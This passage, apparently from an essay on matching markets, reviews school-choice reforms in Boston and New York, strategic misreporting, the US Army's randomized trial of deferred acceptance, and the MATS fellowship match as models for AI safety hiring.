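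Other parents did not know this strategy. Of 15,135 students in the 2001–02 data, 2,910 ranked two of these oversubscribed schools first and second, and 782 of them got no place at any school they had listed. In a rerun of the assignment, 63 of the 782 would have got a place at a listed school if they had deleted their second choice.

That number is small, but it includes only mistakes that researchers can see without knowing what a family really wanted. It leaves out families who settled for a mediocre school because they did not dare to list a better one. Those families counted as successes in Boston's statistics. The system looked healthy because 77% to 86% of students, depending on the grade, got their stated first choice. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) shows how misleading this measure can be. In its model, when families play strategically, the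 share who get their true first choice falls toward zero as the market grows.

The Boston School Committee voted to replace the rule in July 2005. The superintendent argued that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" for parents who strategize badly or not at all.

AI safety employers could recreate the problem with Boston's old school assignment system even without a centralized match. If a fellowship favors applicants who say it is their first choice, an applicant who names a more competitive program instead can end up with neither. Preference signals carry some of the same risk.

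### New York's reform

New York's old high school admissions system suffered from congestion, because its rounds of offers ended before enough students had given up their spare ones. Over 90,000 students a year applied to up to five of more than 500 programs each, and the schools replied in three rounds of letters. In the first round, about 50,000 students got offers, and about 17,000 of them got more than one. These figures come from *The New York City High School Match* by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, who helped design the replacement.

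| | Old system, 2002–03 | New system, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs a student could list | 5 | 12 |
| Offers per student | Often several or none | Usually one |
| Students placed at a school they had not listed | About 30,000 | About 3,000 |

The city lengthened the lists and changed the algorithm at the same time, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to deferred acceptance. But at least 3,000 more students than the year before also got one of their first five choices, and longer lists do not obviously explain that increase.

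Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, estimated how much the reform was worth to students. They measured gains as a share of the difference between sending every child to the nearest school with room and achieving the best possible average result. Coordinating the offers gained about 45% of that difference. Two refinements of the algorithm that theorists have studied at length would have added only 0.6% and 2.7%. Test scores and graduation rates also rose among the kinds of students the old system had most often left without a place.

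If AI safety hiring is similar, the choice of algorithm matters much less than stopping some people from holding several offers while others wait. The applicant who logged 60 hours of applications had three offers in one season and could accept only one. But fellowships can refill a declined place much faster than New York's schools could by letter.

### How schools differ from employers

*The Boston Public School Match*, by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, points out that Boston's school district sets the priorities, so individual schools have no preferences to misreport. The city could therefore consider a different algorithm, recommended by a community task force, that lets two children swap priorities if each prefers the school where the other has priority. Swaps would make little sense in hiring, since a mentor who wants a particular researcher has no reason to take another just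 because two applicants would like to trade.

New York's school admissions are closer to a labor market. State law requires an entrance exam at some of its best-known schools, but many other programs choose at least some of their own students, and principals disagree about whom they want. When choosing among weak readers, some principals prefer students with higher test scores and others prefer students with good attendance.

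Even so, the school cases are better evidence of how applicants fill in their lists than of whether employers would take part, because a city can order its schools to join a match but nobody can order AI companies to.

### Do people rank honestly when it is safe?

Many applicants do not rank their options truthfully, even in markets where they have good reason to be careful. The clearest evidence comes from Israel, where graduate programs in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Before that, departments made offers by telephone on three agreed dates, and in the last round applicants often had to answer before the call ended. Under the new system, some programs offered the same place with and without funding, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The funding was prestigious and had no conditions, so hardly anyone could have preferred the place without it.

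Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 on which applicants could make the mistake of ranking an unfunded place above the same place with funding, or listing only the unfunded one. Applicants did so on 137 of the lists (19.5%), even though the organizers had told them in numerous ways that honest ranking was safe.

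American medical students use a match that has been established for decades. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 of them in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. Seventeen percent said their list did not match their true preferences, but only 5% said they had changed it for strategic reasons. Most of the other students whose lists differed mentioned a partner, family or location. They may have ranked honestly but taken "preferences" to mean their preferences about the training alone.

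Researchers can avoid that ambiguity by paying people according to where they are matched. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave medical students who had just been through the Match a similar task with five imaginary residencies worth between $7.50 and $50. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) ran a longer version with parents, who could earn £55 by getting their best school.

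| Participants | Sign of a false list | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli psychology applicants | Preferred a place without funding | 19.5% |
| US medical students, survey | Said they had ranked strategically | 5% |
| 1,714 US medical students, paid task | Did not rank by payment | 23% |
| Parents in the laboratory, deferred acceptance | Did not rank by payment | 74% |

The parents were new to the algorithm, and the experimenters had told them how many rivals ranked each school first, which may have tempted them to strategize. The medical students had just spent months getting advice on how to rank. Participants in the first year of an AI safety match would probably fall somewhere between these two groups.

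False lists do less damage than these figures suggest. In the experiment with parents, misreporting never helped under deferred acceptance, but it also rarely changed anyone's placement. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (Rees-Jones and Shorrer, 2023) reports that only 2% to 8% of the Israeli mistakes cost the applicant funding, because most of the people who made them would not have got it anyway. Those who did lose funding lost over $5,000 on average. In Hungarian college admissions, 12% to 19% of such mistakes harmed the applicant.

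### Why people still send false lists

Some people carry over habits from other markets, such as ordinary job hunting, where it often makes sense to skip employers who will probably say no. Deferred acceptance removes the reason to skip them, but the proof is hard enough that it first appeared in mathematics and operations research journals, and few applicants will work it out for themselves.

An experiment by Guillen and Veszteg, which Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe, suggests that even honest participants often don't understand why honesty is best. They altered deferred acceptance so that the best strategy was to list schools in reverse order of preference. In the normal version, 68% of participants used the best strategy, but only 16% did in the reversed one. Many people seem to rank honestly because it is the obvious thing to do, which is good enough for a match unless someone persuades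 them to rank differently.

Parents who distrust a matching system may not list every school they would accept. Some parents in Denver and New Orleans listed only one or two schools because they feared that "the system" would give them an unpopular school if they admitted they would accept one.

Other explanations involve feelings about rejection. Applicants may rank a safe employer first so they can say they got what they wanted, rather than learn that a prestigious employer rejected them. They may also want to avoid getting their hopes up. If so, a false list is not entirely a mistake, because it gives them some comfort even though it slightly lowers their chance of getting the job they prefer.

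A low chance of success makes people more likely to submit a false list. Hassidim and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which participants received a hint about their priority before ranking prizes. They estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to submit a false list after the worst hint as after the best one. AI safety applicants, who have a low chance of being hired, might be especially tempted to rank safer options above the ones they prefer. Those who reach the ranking stage will have had interviews, though, so their chances will be much better.

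Technical ability does not reliably keep applicants from misreporting their preferences. In the Israeli match, misreporting was more common among weaker applicants, but Freer and colleagues found that people who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to rank honestly. Clever people who enjoy games may look for a way to beat honest ranking when none exists.

Organizers should probably keep their advice short. In one classroom experiment with another strategy-proof algorithm, plainly telling students to rank honestly led more of them to do so, but explaining how the algorithm worked led fewer to do so. Advice from earlier participants can also make honest ranking less common over time. In a field as small as AI safety, one confident post about how to game the match could noticeably reduce honest ranking.

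### How employers can gain from false reports

Deferred acceptance guarantees only the proposing side that ranking honestly won't lead to a worse match. New York's deputy schools chancellor said that under the city's old system, a school with 100 places might declare 40 and fill the other 60 outside the process. An employer in a deferred acceptance match can sometimes gain by withholding places in the same way, even when applicants propose and everyone else is honest.

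Suppose a large laboratory has two posts and a small one has one:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | Small lab | Large lab | |
| Kim | Large lab | Small lab | |
| Lev | Large lab | Small lab | |
| Large lab | Jo | Kim | Lev |
| Small lab | Lev | Jo | Kim |

If everyone is honest, the large lab gets Kim and Lev, and the small lab gets Jo. Suppose instead that the large lab declares only one post. It holds Kim and rejects Lev, who applies to the small lab. The small lab prefers Lev and drops Jo. Jo applies to the large lab, which drops Kim for her. Kim ends up unmatched, so after the match the large lab hires Kim for the post it hid. It now has Jo and Kim instead of Kim and Lev.

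The large lab could get the same result by declaring both posts and leaving Lev off its list. But this is riskier, because if the small lab preferred Jo, the large lab would fill only one post in the match. If it had hidden a post instead, it could hire Lev afterward and be no worse off. Hiding posts is safest where good applicants remain after the match, as many would in AI safety.

*Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) cites a proof by Kojima and Pathak that employers can gain less from such tricks as a market grows, provided applicants' lists stay short. The example helps explain why. The large lab gains only because rejecting Lev starts a chain of moves that brings Jo back to it. In a large market, the chain is much more likely to end somewhere else, for instance at an employer with an empty post.

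AI safety organizations probably can't rely on this result because their field is too small. The result describes what happens as a market grows, without specifying how large the market must be. AI safety organizations advertise far fewer research posts in a year than the residency match fills at once, and a specialty within the field may have only a handful of teams competing for the same people. Those teams also know one another, so they can guess each other's lists better than hospitals can.

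The surplus of applicants should make it harder for employers to gain from false lists, because a chain of rejections also ends when a rejected applicant has no employers left to try. The organizers could estimate the remaining risk by running the algorithm twice on the same lists, once with applicants proposing and once with employers proposing. If the lists are honest and both versions give the same result, no employer with a single post could have gained by submitting a false list, though an employer with several posts still might have.

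Hidden posts would be harder to detect than hidden school seats, because a district can count a school's seats but outsiders cannot easily check how many people a nonprofit can afford to hire. Funders could ask grantees to state in their grant applications, months before the match, how many posts they will have.

### The case for successive offers

Applicants need to know what they want before they can rank their options. Finding out takes work, and much of that work is wasted on places that will never make them an offer.

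Evidence from German university admissions suggests that this affects what students choose. The national clearinghouse uses a version of deferred acceptance in which universities propose, but according to ZEW, a German economic research institute, the first stage is extended and takes place in real time. Students receive actual offers, which they can hold while they wait for others, and they can reorder their lists during this stage.

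*Preference Discovery in University Admissions* (Grenet, He and Kübler, 2022) found that students accepted early offers more often than later ones, although the early offers were no more desirable. If students already knew their preferences, the order would not matter. The likely explanation, which survey evidence supports, is that an offer gives a student good reason to look closely at that university, and the student may never look as closely at one whose offer comes later. *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"* (Rosmer, 2024) reproduced the main results from the same data, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't test the explanation.

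An experiment in Artemov and Pan (2026), *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, shows why the value of learning about a school depends on an applicant's chances of admission. School A pays every student 30 Australian dollars. School B pays 40 or 10 with equal probability, and a student can pay to find out which before choosing. Without this information, someone who is sure of a place at A would choose A and get 30. With it, they would choose B only when it pays 40 and would average 35, so the information is worth up to 5 dollars to them. Someone with no chance at A will go to B regardless, so the information is worth nothing to them.

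When a student who could have had a place at school A discovers that school B suits them better, they free a place at A for someone else. In theory, students as a group can therefore do better when they know their priority only roughly, because more of them then bother to learn which school suits them. But in the laboratory, students did best when they knew their exact priority, since they made fewer mistakes.

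Grenet and colleagues propose sending early offers in batches, so that students know which offers they have before they investigate universities. Batching would also stop a university from gaining an advantage by making its offer a few days before the others.

Receiving some offers before having to rank programs could save AI safety applicants considerable time. Suppose someone has interviewed with six fellowships and would need five hours to investigate each properly, by reading the mentors' recent papers and talking to former fellows. Investigating all six before ranking them would take 30 hours. If two made offers first, the applicant could investigate only those, which would take ten hours. The benefit would be smaller if applicants had already learned in interviews most of what they needed to know.

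Choosing among real offers may also prevent some false lists, because an applicant holding two offers can pick the better one without trusting an algorithm to do it. In an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, fewer people made mistakes when they took turns choosing from what was still available than when they submitted a ranking in advance, although honesty was the best strategy in both versions.

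Making offers in successive rounds takes time, and applicants may put off investigating their options while they wait to see what others do. New York's three rounds of letters were too few to place everyone. Offers must also stay open, as they did in Germany, or applicants will have no time to investigate.

Fellowships with similar start dates could send their first offers on the same day and give applicants two weeks to investigate them. Shared software could notify a program as soon as an applicant gave up its offer, so that the program could make another the same day. The fellowships would also need to persuade applicants to give up unwanted offers promptly, to avoid the late rush of replies that doctoral departments get. After two or three rounds of offers, an algorithm could fill the remaining places.

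## The US Army's randomized trial of deferred acceptance

Few studies can show whether people do better in the jobs an algorithm gives them than in the jobs they would have got otherwise, because a clearinghouse usually replaces the old system for everyone at once and leaves no comparison group. *Deferred Acceptance Mechanisms Can Improve Match Quality* (Davis, 2016) studied a pilot that matched Teach for America teachers to schools, but the pilot was not randomized.

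In 2019 the US Army used deferred acceptance in about half of a large set of officer job markets, chosen at random, and left the rest to its personnel managers. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) followed the officers for two years. Econometrica published the paper in March 2026.

### How Army officers get their jobs

Officers generally change jobs every three years. In the fall of 2019, more than 14,000 officers who were due to move the next summer looked for jobs in about 500 units through an online marketplace. The Army divides the marketplace into separate markets by rank and occupation, so infantry captains compete only with other infantry captains. The average market in the trial had about 83 officers and 116 jobs.

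Officers post a profile with their past assignments, education and skills, and units describe their jobs. The two sides can talk and hold informal interviews, but they may also rank each other without meeting. They can change their rankings at any time during the six to eight weeks the marketplace is open. The 2019 round was the first in which every moving officer could see every job, according to Army Times' *Choose your job* (2020).

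Neither side sees the other's full list, but a unit can see whether an officer has ranked one of its jobs in the top 10% of those available, and an officer can see whether a unit has ranked them at all. In a market with 200 jobs, each officer therefore sends 20 signals, which they can later withdraw. Economists on the job market get only two signals and can't withdraw them. Over half of officers admitted ranking some job higher because the unit would see the signal.

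Traditionally, a career manager reads both sides' lists and assigns the jobs by hand. Career managers are officers who do this work for two or three years. They typically began by placing the roughly 10% of officers who had special circumstances, such as a spouse in the military. They then matched officers and units that had ranked each other first, as the Army asked them to do where possible. Finally, they placed everyone else as they saw fit.

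### How the trial worked

The trial covered 9,577 officers in 115 markets. Davis and colleagues assigned 59 markets to deferred acceptance and 56 to the traditional method, randomizing within groups of similar rank and occupation. The Army had already excluded about 4,000 specialists, such as lawyers and chaplains.

In the first group, managers placed the special cases and then ran the algorithm, with officers proposing. They reviewed the results and changed the matches of 5% to 10% of officers, mainly to keep people out of jobs they weren't qualified for.

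Nobody could go unmatched, because the Army first removed jobs until there was one for each officer and then completed everyone's preference list. It added the unranked jobs and officers below the ranked ones, ordering them partly at random and partly by its own priorities.

Some managers did not follow the assignment. In the paper's first version, Davis and colleagues reported that 53 of the 59 markets assigned to the algorithm used it, as did eight of the 56 not assigned to it. The results compare markets by assignment, so they somewhat understate the effect of using the algorithm.

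### What changed and what did not

*An Experimental Evaluation of a Matching Market Mechanism* (Davis 2019), the trial's registration, listed four main outcomes in advance: honest ranking, how high each side had ranked its match, performance, and retention. The last column below corrects for the number of related outcomes tested, because with enough tests a few will look significant by chance.

| | Traditional method | Effect of the algorithm | p-value | Corrected p-value |
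|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in at least one blocking pair | 9.6% | −3.2 points | <0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average position of the job on the officer's list | 7.9 | 1.3 places better | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Average position of the officer on the unit's list | 2.7 | 0.4 places better | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Officers who said their list always reflected their true preferences | 23.8% | +2.4 points | 0.001 | 0.09 |
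| Officers who said their first choice was genuine, asked before the market closed | 84.4% | +1.2 points | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| The same, asked when they learned their match | 69.4% | −0.4 points | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Still in the Army after one year | 93.4% | +1.1 points | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Still in the Army after two years | 84.9% | +0.3 points | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Top performance ratings, first year | 48.3% | −0.6 points | 0.46 | 0.65 |
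| Top performance ratings, second year | 49.8% | −1.0 points | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Promoted within two years | 29.6% | +0.5 points | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The fall in blocking pairs is the most reliable result. It would have been larger if every market had used the algorithm and no manager had overruled it. But even under the traditional method, 90% of officers were in no blocking pair, at least judging by the lists people submitted.

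Both sides got partners they had ranked somewhat higher. These figures leave out the 15% of officers who got a job they had not ranked and the 30% of units that got an officer they had not ranked. The algorithm hardly changed either share. The improvements are also uncertain after correction. Under a less strict correction, the result is significant for units (0.03) but not for officers (0.08).

*An Experimental Evaluation of a Matching Market Mechanism*, the research team's summary of the project for the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that the algorithm "significantly improved satisfaction." That is true only if a higher-ranked match counts as satisfaction. When officers rated their new assignments, the difference was 0.05 standard deviations and could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

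Honesty improved a little. Even with the algorithm, only about a quarter of officers said their list always reflected what they wanted.

The effect on retention did not last. In the first year, 5.5% of officers left under deferred acceptance, compared with 6.6% without it. By the second year the difference was 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.5. Before the trial, Davis and colleagues had calculated that the smallest first-year change it could reliably detect was 1.6 points. The observed difference of 1.1 points is below that threshold, so it may exaggerate a real effect or be due to chance.

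The algorithm had no detectable effect on officers' performance. The confidence intervals rule out an increase in top ratings of more than about one point in either year. However, a senior supervisor may give the top rating to no more than 49% of the officers they evaluate, so the share of top ratings could barely rise even if better matches made everyone more productive. Promotion boards also rank officers against one another. The trial therefore shows that officers placed by the algorithm didn't outperform their colleagues, but it doesn't rule out a benefit to the Army as a whole.

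With the algorithm, managers settled the final matches 3.4 days sooner than under the traditional method, which took 25 days on average. The Army has since adopted deferred acceptance for all these markets.

### New managers and experienced ones

Just over half of the career managers were doing the job for the first time. The algorithm seems to have helped their officers most:

| Effect of the algorithm | New managers | Experienced managers |
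|---|---|---|
| Still in the Army after one year | +1.9 points | −0.6 points |
| Promoted within two years | +2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Ranking by the promotion board | +2.2 percentiles | −1.7 percentiles |
| Days to settle the final matches | −6.5 | +1.3 |

Each effect is statistically significant for new managers, but none is for experienced managers. Davis and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can substitute for experience. This is plausible because an experienced manager may know that a certain job needs someone patient, or that a certain commander ranks officers badly.

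I'd be wrong to lean on this too heavily.

The paper's first version did not feature the comparison, the public part of the registration does not mention it, and nobody assigned managers to markets at random. It is also odd that the gains in promotions and promotion board rankings under new managers come with apparent losses of similar size under experienced ones.

### Deals over first choices

Under either method, about 45% of officers got the job they had ranked first, in a unit that had also ranked them first. This could mean that officers and units often want each other, or that they privately agree to rank each other first.

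Davis and colleagues separated the two using units that advertised several identical jobs. Such a unit must rank officers separately for each job. Suppose it has three identical jobs and ranks an officer first for the second one. An officer who wants to join the unit but hasn't spoken to it has no reason to prefer the second job and should pick it about a third of the time. Just over 90% of officers in this position picked the job for which the unit had ranked them first. That was 44 percentage points above the highest figure in 10,000 simulations of officers choosing at random.

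Some of this may come from the platform itself, which shows officers that a unit has ranked them for a job. Choosing the right one of three identical jobs also does no harm if the officer wants that unit. The surveys are better evidence that officers gave up jobs they preferred. In 2020, when every market used the algorithm, 66% of respondents said they had altered their list to secure a mutual first choice, and 46% said they would have put a different job first if the Army had guaranteed it. In 2021, 58% said they had altered their list, and 38% said the job they put first was not their true favorite, though for more than half of those it was in their top three.

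Before the 2021 round, the Army made everyone agree not to ask the other side about its preferences, a rule modeled on the residency match's code of conduct. The two sides still ranked each other first more often than during the trial.

These deals can be rational even though deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for officers. The proof assumes that an officer's list doesn't affect how units rank them. Suppose three officers all value job A at 10, job B at 7 and job C at 1. The units offering A and C rank the officers at random, but the unit offering B favors anyone who promises to rank it first. If all three officers rank honestly, each has an equal chance of getting each job, for an average value of 6. If one of them instead promises to rank B first, and does so, that officer is certain to get B, worth 7.

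In Newcastle, hospitals and students made such deals under an unstable algorithm. The Army's experience suggests that a stable algorithm doesn't end these deals if employers reward the promise. AI safety employers might well reward it, because a small team wants people who are keen to join. Applicants would also find it hard to break a promise to someone they will keep meeting. Davis and colleagues expect more of this communication in organizations smaller than the Army.

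### What limited the gain

The algorithm directly decided the jobs of only about 28% of officers in the markets assigned to it. Another 45% had mutual first choices, which managers mostly honored anyway. Managers placed the remaining 27%, including the special cases, the matches they overruled and the markets where they ignored the algorithm.

Officers also wanted different things. The average correlation between two officers' lists in the same market was below 0.1, where 1 would mean identical lists and 0 unrelated ones. When people rarely compete for the same job, a competent manager can please most of them without an algorithm. At the other extreme, if everyone had the same list, no algorithm could improve the average officer's position on it, because one person's gain would be another's loss. An algorithm has most to offer between these extremes. (Some of the variety may come from the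 deals. The average correlation was 0.17 a year earlier, when few units ranked officers and there was less reason to court them.)

Officers ranked about a third of the jobs open to them, but units ranked only about 5% of the available officers, or roughly eight per job. For the remaining officers, the algorithm used an order the Army had filled in, so it couldn't find a unit's best match among officers the unit had never considered.

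Officers ranked jobs in Europe more than 40 places higher than otherwise similar jobs in the northeastern United States, and jobs in coastal counties about 20 places higher than inland ones. Giving officers a job they ranked higher for its location may make them happier without making them better at it. AI safety researchers probably rank jobs more by the research and the supervisor. If so, getting a job they ranked higher might improve their work more than it did for officers.

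Comparing people who got their first choice with people who didn't can overstate that benefit. Units compete for the best Army officers, so those officers get their first choice more often. Officers who got their first choice were 11 percentage points more likely to receive a top rating in the first year, but the trial found no such benefit from the algorithm. Comparing fellows who got their favorite mentor with those who didn't would have the same problem.

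### What carries over to AI safety

The Army trial is the best evidence available on whether deferred acceptance improves job matches. It suggests that an AI safety match would probably produce fewer blocking pairs and save its administrators some time, but the case for adopting one can't rest on large gains in performance or retention.

The Army, however, was replacing one central system with another. It can order officers and units to take part, it sets pay by rank, and no rival army can hire its officers before the market closes. AI safety organizations would be moving from separate hiring to a match. The gain could be much larger than the Army's, as it was in New York's schools, or negative if the strongest employers stayed out. The trial also can't show whether a match would prevent exploding offers or unraveling, because neither could occur in the Army.

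The trial also involved officers who already had jobs, and all of them got a post, whereas most applicants to AI safety fellowships are rejected. The closest parallel in AI safety is a single program that has already admitted its fellows and must divide them among mentors, though MATS lets its mentors choose their own fellows.

Employers may worry about letting an algorithm make such decisions, but some evidence suggests that experience eases this worry. In *A position assignment experiment among active duty United States Navy physicians*, Childers, Mingo and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of doctors surveyed before a pilot preferred deferred acceptance to the traditional process. Afterward, 79% of participating doctors and 88% of the commands wanted to keep it. The two surveys covered different groups and seem to have asked different questions, so attitudes probably changed less than these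 figures suggest.

AI safety programs could not easily run a trial like the Army's. A program that split 120 fellows evenly between two methods could reliably detect a change in retention only if it were close to 20 percentage points. The largest average effect on retention in the Army's trial was about one percentage point.

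## The match inside the MATS research fellowship

MATS already runs a small two-sided match. Applicants rank the streams they want to join, and each stream's mentors rank the applicants they want. MATS then uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

MATS does not appear to publish the rule that turns these lists into offers. It could be deferred acceptance, another algorithm, or staff comparing the lists by hand. Applicants would benefit from knowing which. If the rule is deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, they can rank an unlikely stream first without hurting their chances at the others. Under a rule like the one Boston formerly used to assign school places, the same ranking could lose them a place they would otherwise have got in another stream.

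The single offer seems to be fairly new. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the winter 2026 cohort, applicants who succeeded with several mentors used to be able to choose between them. Now nobody holds a place in one stream while considering another, so the second stream can turn to its next candidate at once. But applicants can no longer compare two real offers, and the German university data suggest that people examine an option most closely once they have an offer.

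MATS can run a match because it controls most of what independent employers would have to negotiate. Each cohort starts on one date, and full-time fellows all get the same stipend ($1,600 a week for winter 2027). MATS also decides how many fellows each mentor gets, so a mentor would find it hard to hide a place and fill it after the match. For one earlier cohort, MATS based those numbers partly on advisors' ratings of the mentors. The mentors MATS lists for winter 2027 include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. It is encouraging that researchers at competing employers accept one matching process, but it is for a fellowship of about three months that MATS pays for, not for permanent staff.

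### From separate reviews to a central one

For the winter 2026 cohort, MATS required applicants to complete a common form and then apply separately to each stream. Some streams added coding tests or interviews, and MATS warned that the process was not standardized across streams. There was also a partial central review.

Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a fully central review, which had three stages:

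1. Applicants described their background and chose broad research tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. Language models scored the remaining applicants against set criteria. On the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The score decided most of who went on.
3. Applicants who passed applied to streams, and each stream reviewed and ranked its own applicants.

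Most public information about the results comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026. Its technical notes cite an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so a model probably did much of the work. Many of the samples are small, and in several places the text contradicts the tables, which are probably more reliable.

Applications rose sharply with the change, as they did when ERAS made it easier to apply for residencies. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, compared with 1,296 for the cohort before and between 878 and 1,454 for each of the three before that. However, applicants to the winter 2026 cohort had to complete at least one stream application before MATS would consider them, whereas MATS estimated that the general form for summer 2026 took one or two hours. Some of the extra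 applicants may be people who would once have given up halfway, and interest in AI safety was also growing.

### The summer 2026 cohort

After removing duplicates, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 applicants:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% |
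| Got a work test, interview or other response from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people on the streams' lists went onto a waitlist. Central scoring made the largest cut, removing 1,187 people. Only 189 people reached the matching step. More than 90% of applicants did not, so even a perfect matching algorithm could not have changed their results.

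Central review did not end congestion in the streams. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applications to 46 streams, or about 200 per stream. Streams ranked the applicant in 257 of them, about one in 36. A language model had advised each stream on whom to consider, but it recommended 91% of the applications, so it can't have saved the streams much reading. Its rejections were more informative, since streams ranked the applicant in only six of the 803 applications it advised against.

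These applications came from 1,059 people, an average of almost nine streams each, so the autumn 2026 fellow who wrote essays for nine streams was quite typical. Only 804 people reached stream review. The analysis does not explain the difference, so streams may not have read every application.

MATS sets no limit on the number of streams an applicant can apply to, and a limit would be the simplest way to reduce the number of applications streams have to read. MATS could also let streams see which applicants had ranked them in the top three and read those applications first. But streams would then learn applicants' preferences from the rankings, and it would no longer be safe for applicants to rank honestly.

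### First choices and stability

By the time of the analysis, 108 people had accepted offers. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* shows where each had ranked the stream they joined:

| Position on the applicant's list | Number who accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| No listed position | 18 | 17% |

Sixty-six of the 108 got one of their top three choices, or 73% of the 90 people whose stream had a listed position. The other 18 seem mostly not to have submitted a list.

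MATS takes these figures as a sign that the ranking system works. The results are good for people who applied to many streams, but a good matching rule is only one possible reason. Applicants tend to rank the research they know best first, and the mentors who do that research are most likely to want them. Many would have ended up in the same streams if each mentor had made offers directly.

The figures also can't show whether the match was stable. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank stream P first and stream Q second, and each stream has one place. P prefers Ana. If Ana goes to P and Ben goes to Q, the match is stable. If Ben goes to P and Ana goes to Q, Ana and P are a blocking pair. In both cases, one person gets their first choice and the other gets their second, so a table like the one above would look the same.

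MATS holds both sides' rankings, so it could check for blocking pairs, in which an applicant and a stream would both have preferred each other to the result they got. For each of the fifty people who accepted a stream they had ranked second or lower, it would check whether any stream they preferred had left a place empty or taken someone it ranked below them. It would also check whether any stream passed over someone on the waitlist for a person it had ranked lower. As a rough comparison, 9.6% of Army officers were in a blocking pair under the Army's traditional method.

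Eighteen of the 126 people with offers had not accepted by the time of the analysis. Some may have preferred another fellowship or a job. A match inside one program stops people from holding two of its places, but not from holding offers from other programs.

### How much was there to resolve?

An algorithm is useful mainly when several streams want the same person. The published totals don't show how often this happened, but they do set an upper limit. The 46 streams made 257 rankings covering 189 people, so each person was on about 1.4 lists on average. Subtracting one ranking for each person leaves 68, so at most 68 people, or 36% of those ranked, could have been on more than one list.

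This ceiling is approximate because the 257 rankings leave out two streams, one that selects its fellows separately and a large pooled one, and some of the 189 people may have been ranked only by those streams. Another table in the analysis omits every stream that ranked fewer than five people, so its total of just 206 rankings across 25 streams is not good evidence that there was hardly any overlap.

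Most of the people ranked by any stream seem to have been ranked by only one. Their own ranking of the streams could hardly affect where they went, because only one stream would take them. Many of the 24 people who joined their fourth choice or lower probably did so because the streams they preferred had not ranked them, so a different algorithm would not have helped them.

One reason not to dismiss the matching step is that the applicants who appear on more than one list probably include some of the strongest candidates, for whom a good allocation may matter most. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* found that applicants with higher central scores tended to appear on more lists, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

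Short lists also hide some of the competition for applicants. The 46 streams ranked fewer than six people each on average. A mentor with two places may stop at six names even though the tenth candidate would have been fine. Streams may also leave off people they expect to lose, just as a second-tier employer may interview a safer candidate instead of a stronger one. MATS could measure demand better by counting how many streams interviewed each applicant.

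A match across several programs might have more conflicts to resolve than the one inside MATS. The applicant who logged 60 hours had offers from three programs, which suggests that programs compete for some people. Organizers could check this with little effort by asking a few programs to let a trusted third party compare their final lists for one season.

### What streams look for

Low overlap would make sense if streams wanted different kinds of people, and there is some evidence that they do. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimated which scores best predicted a place on a list in each area of empirical research. Interpretability streams put the most weight on mathematics and research skills. Streams working on AI control, which studies how to safely use models that might be untrustworthy, favored software engineering and soft skills. In streams that test for dangerous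 capabilities, no skill stood out, and people with higher soft-skills scores were somewhat less likely to make the list.

Streams also differed in how closely they followed the central score. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the score with how each of 25 streams ranked its candidates. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

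| Correlation with the central score | Number of streams |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 12 |
| Below 0 | 7 |

The correlations run from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. Much of this range could be noise, because most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer. With five people, a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, about a third of the time. The comparison also covers only people whom streams had chosen to rank, who probably differ less from one another than applicants in general do. The results support the view that streams use some criteria of their own, but they can't show which streams do.

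The central score is a moderately good guide to who makes a list at all. About 68% of the time, an empirical applicant who made a stream's list had a higher score than one who applied to streams but didn't make a list, where chance would give 50%. The figure for the whole empirical pool is 82%, but that is partly circular, because people with low scores rarely got as far as a stream.

### A cutoff that would have removed a quarter of the list

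Mentors can't rank applicants whom the central score has removed, even those they might have wanted most. The resulting match still looks fine, much as a residency match looks stable when a hospital never interviewed the applicant it would have liked best. A strict cutoff can therefore do more harm than a mediocre matching algorithm.

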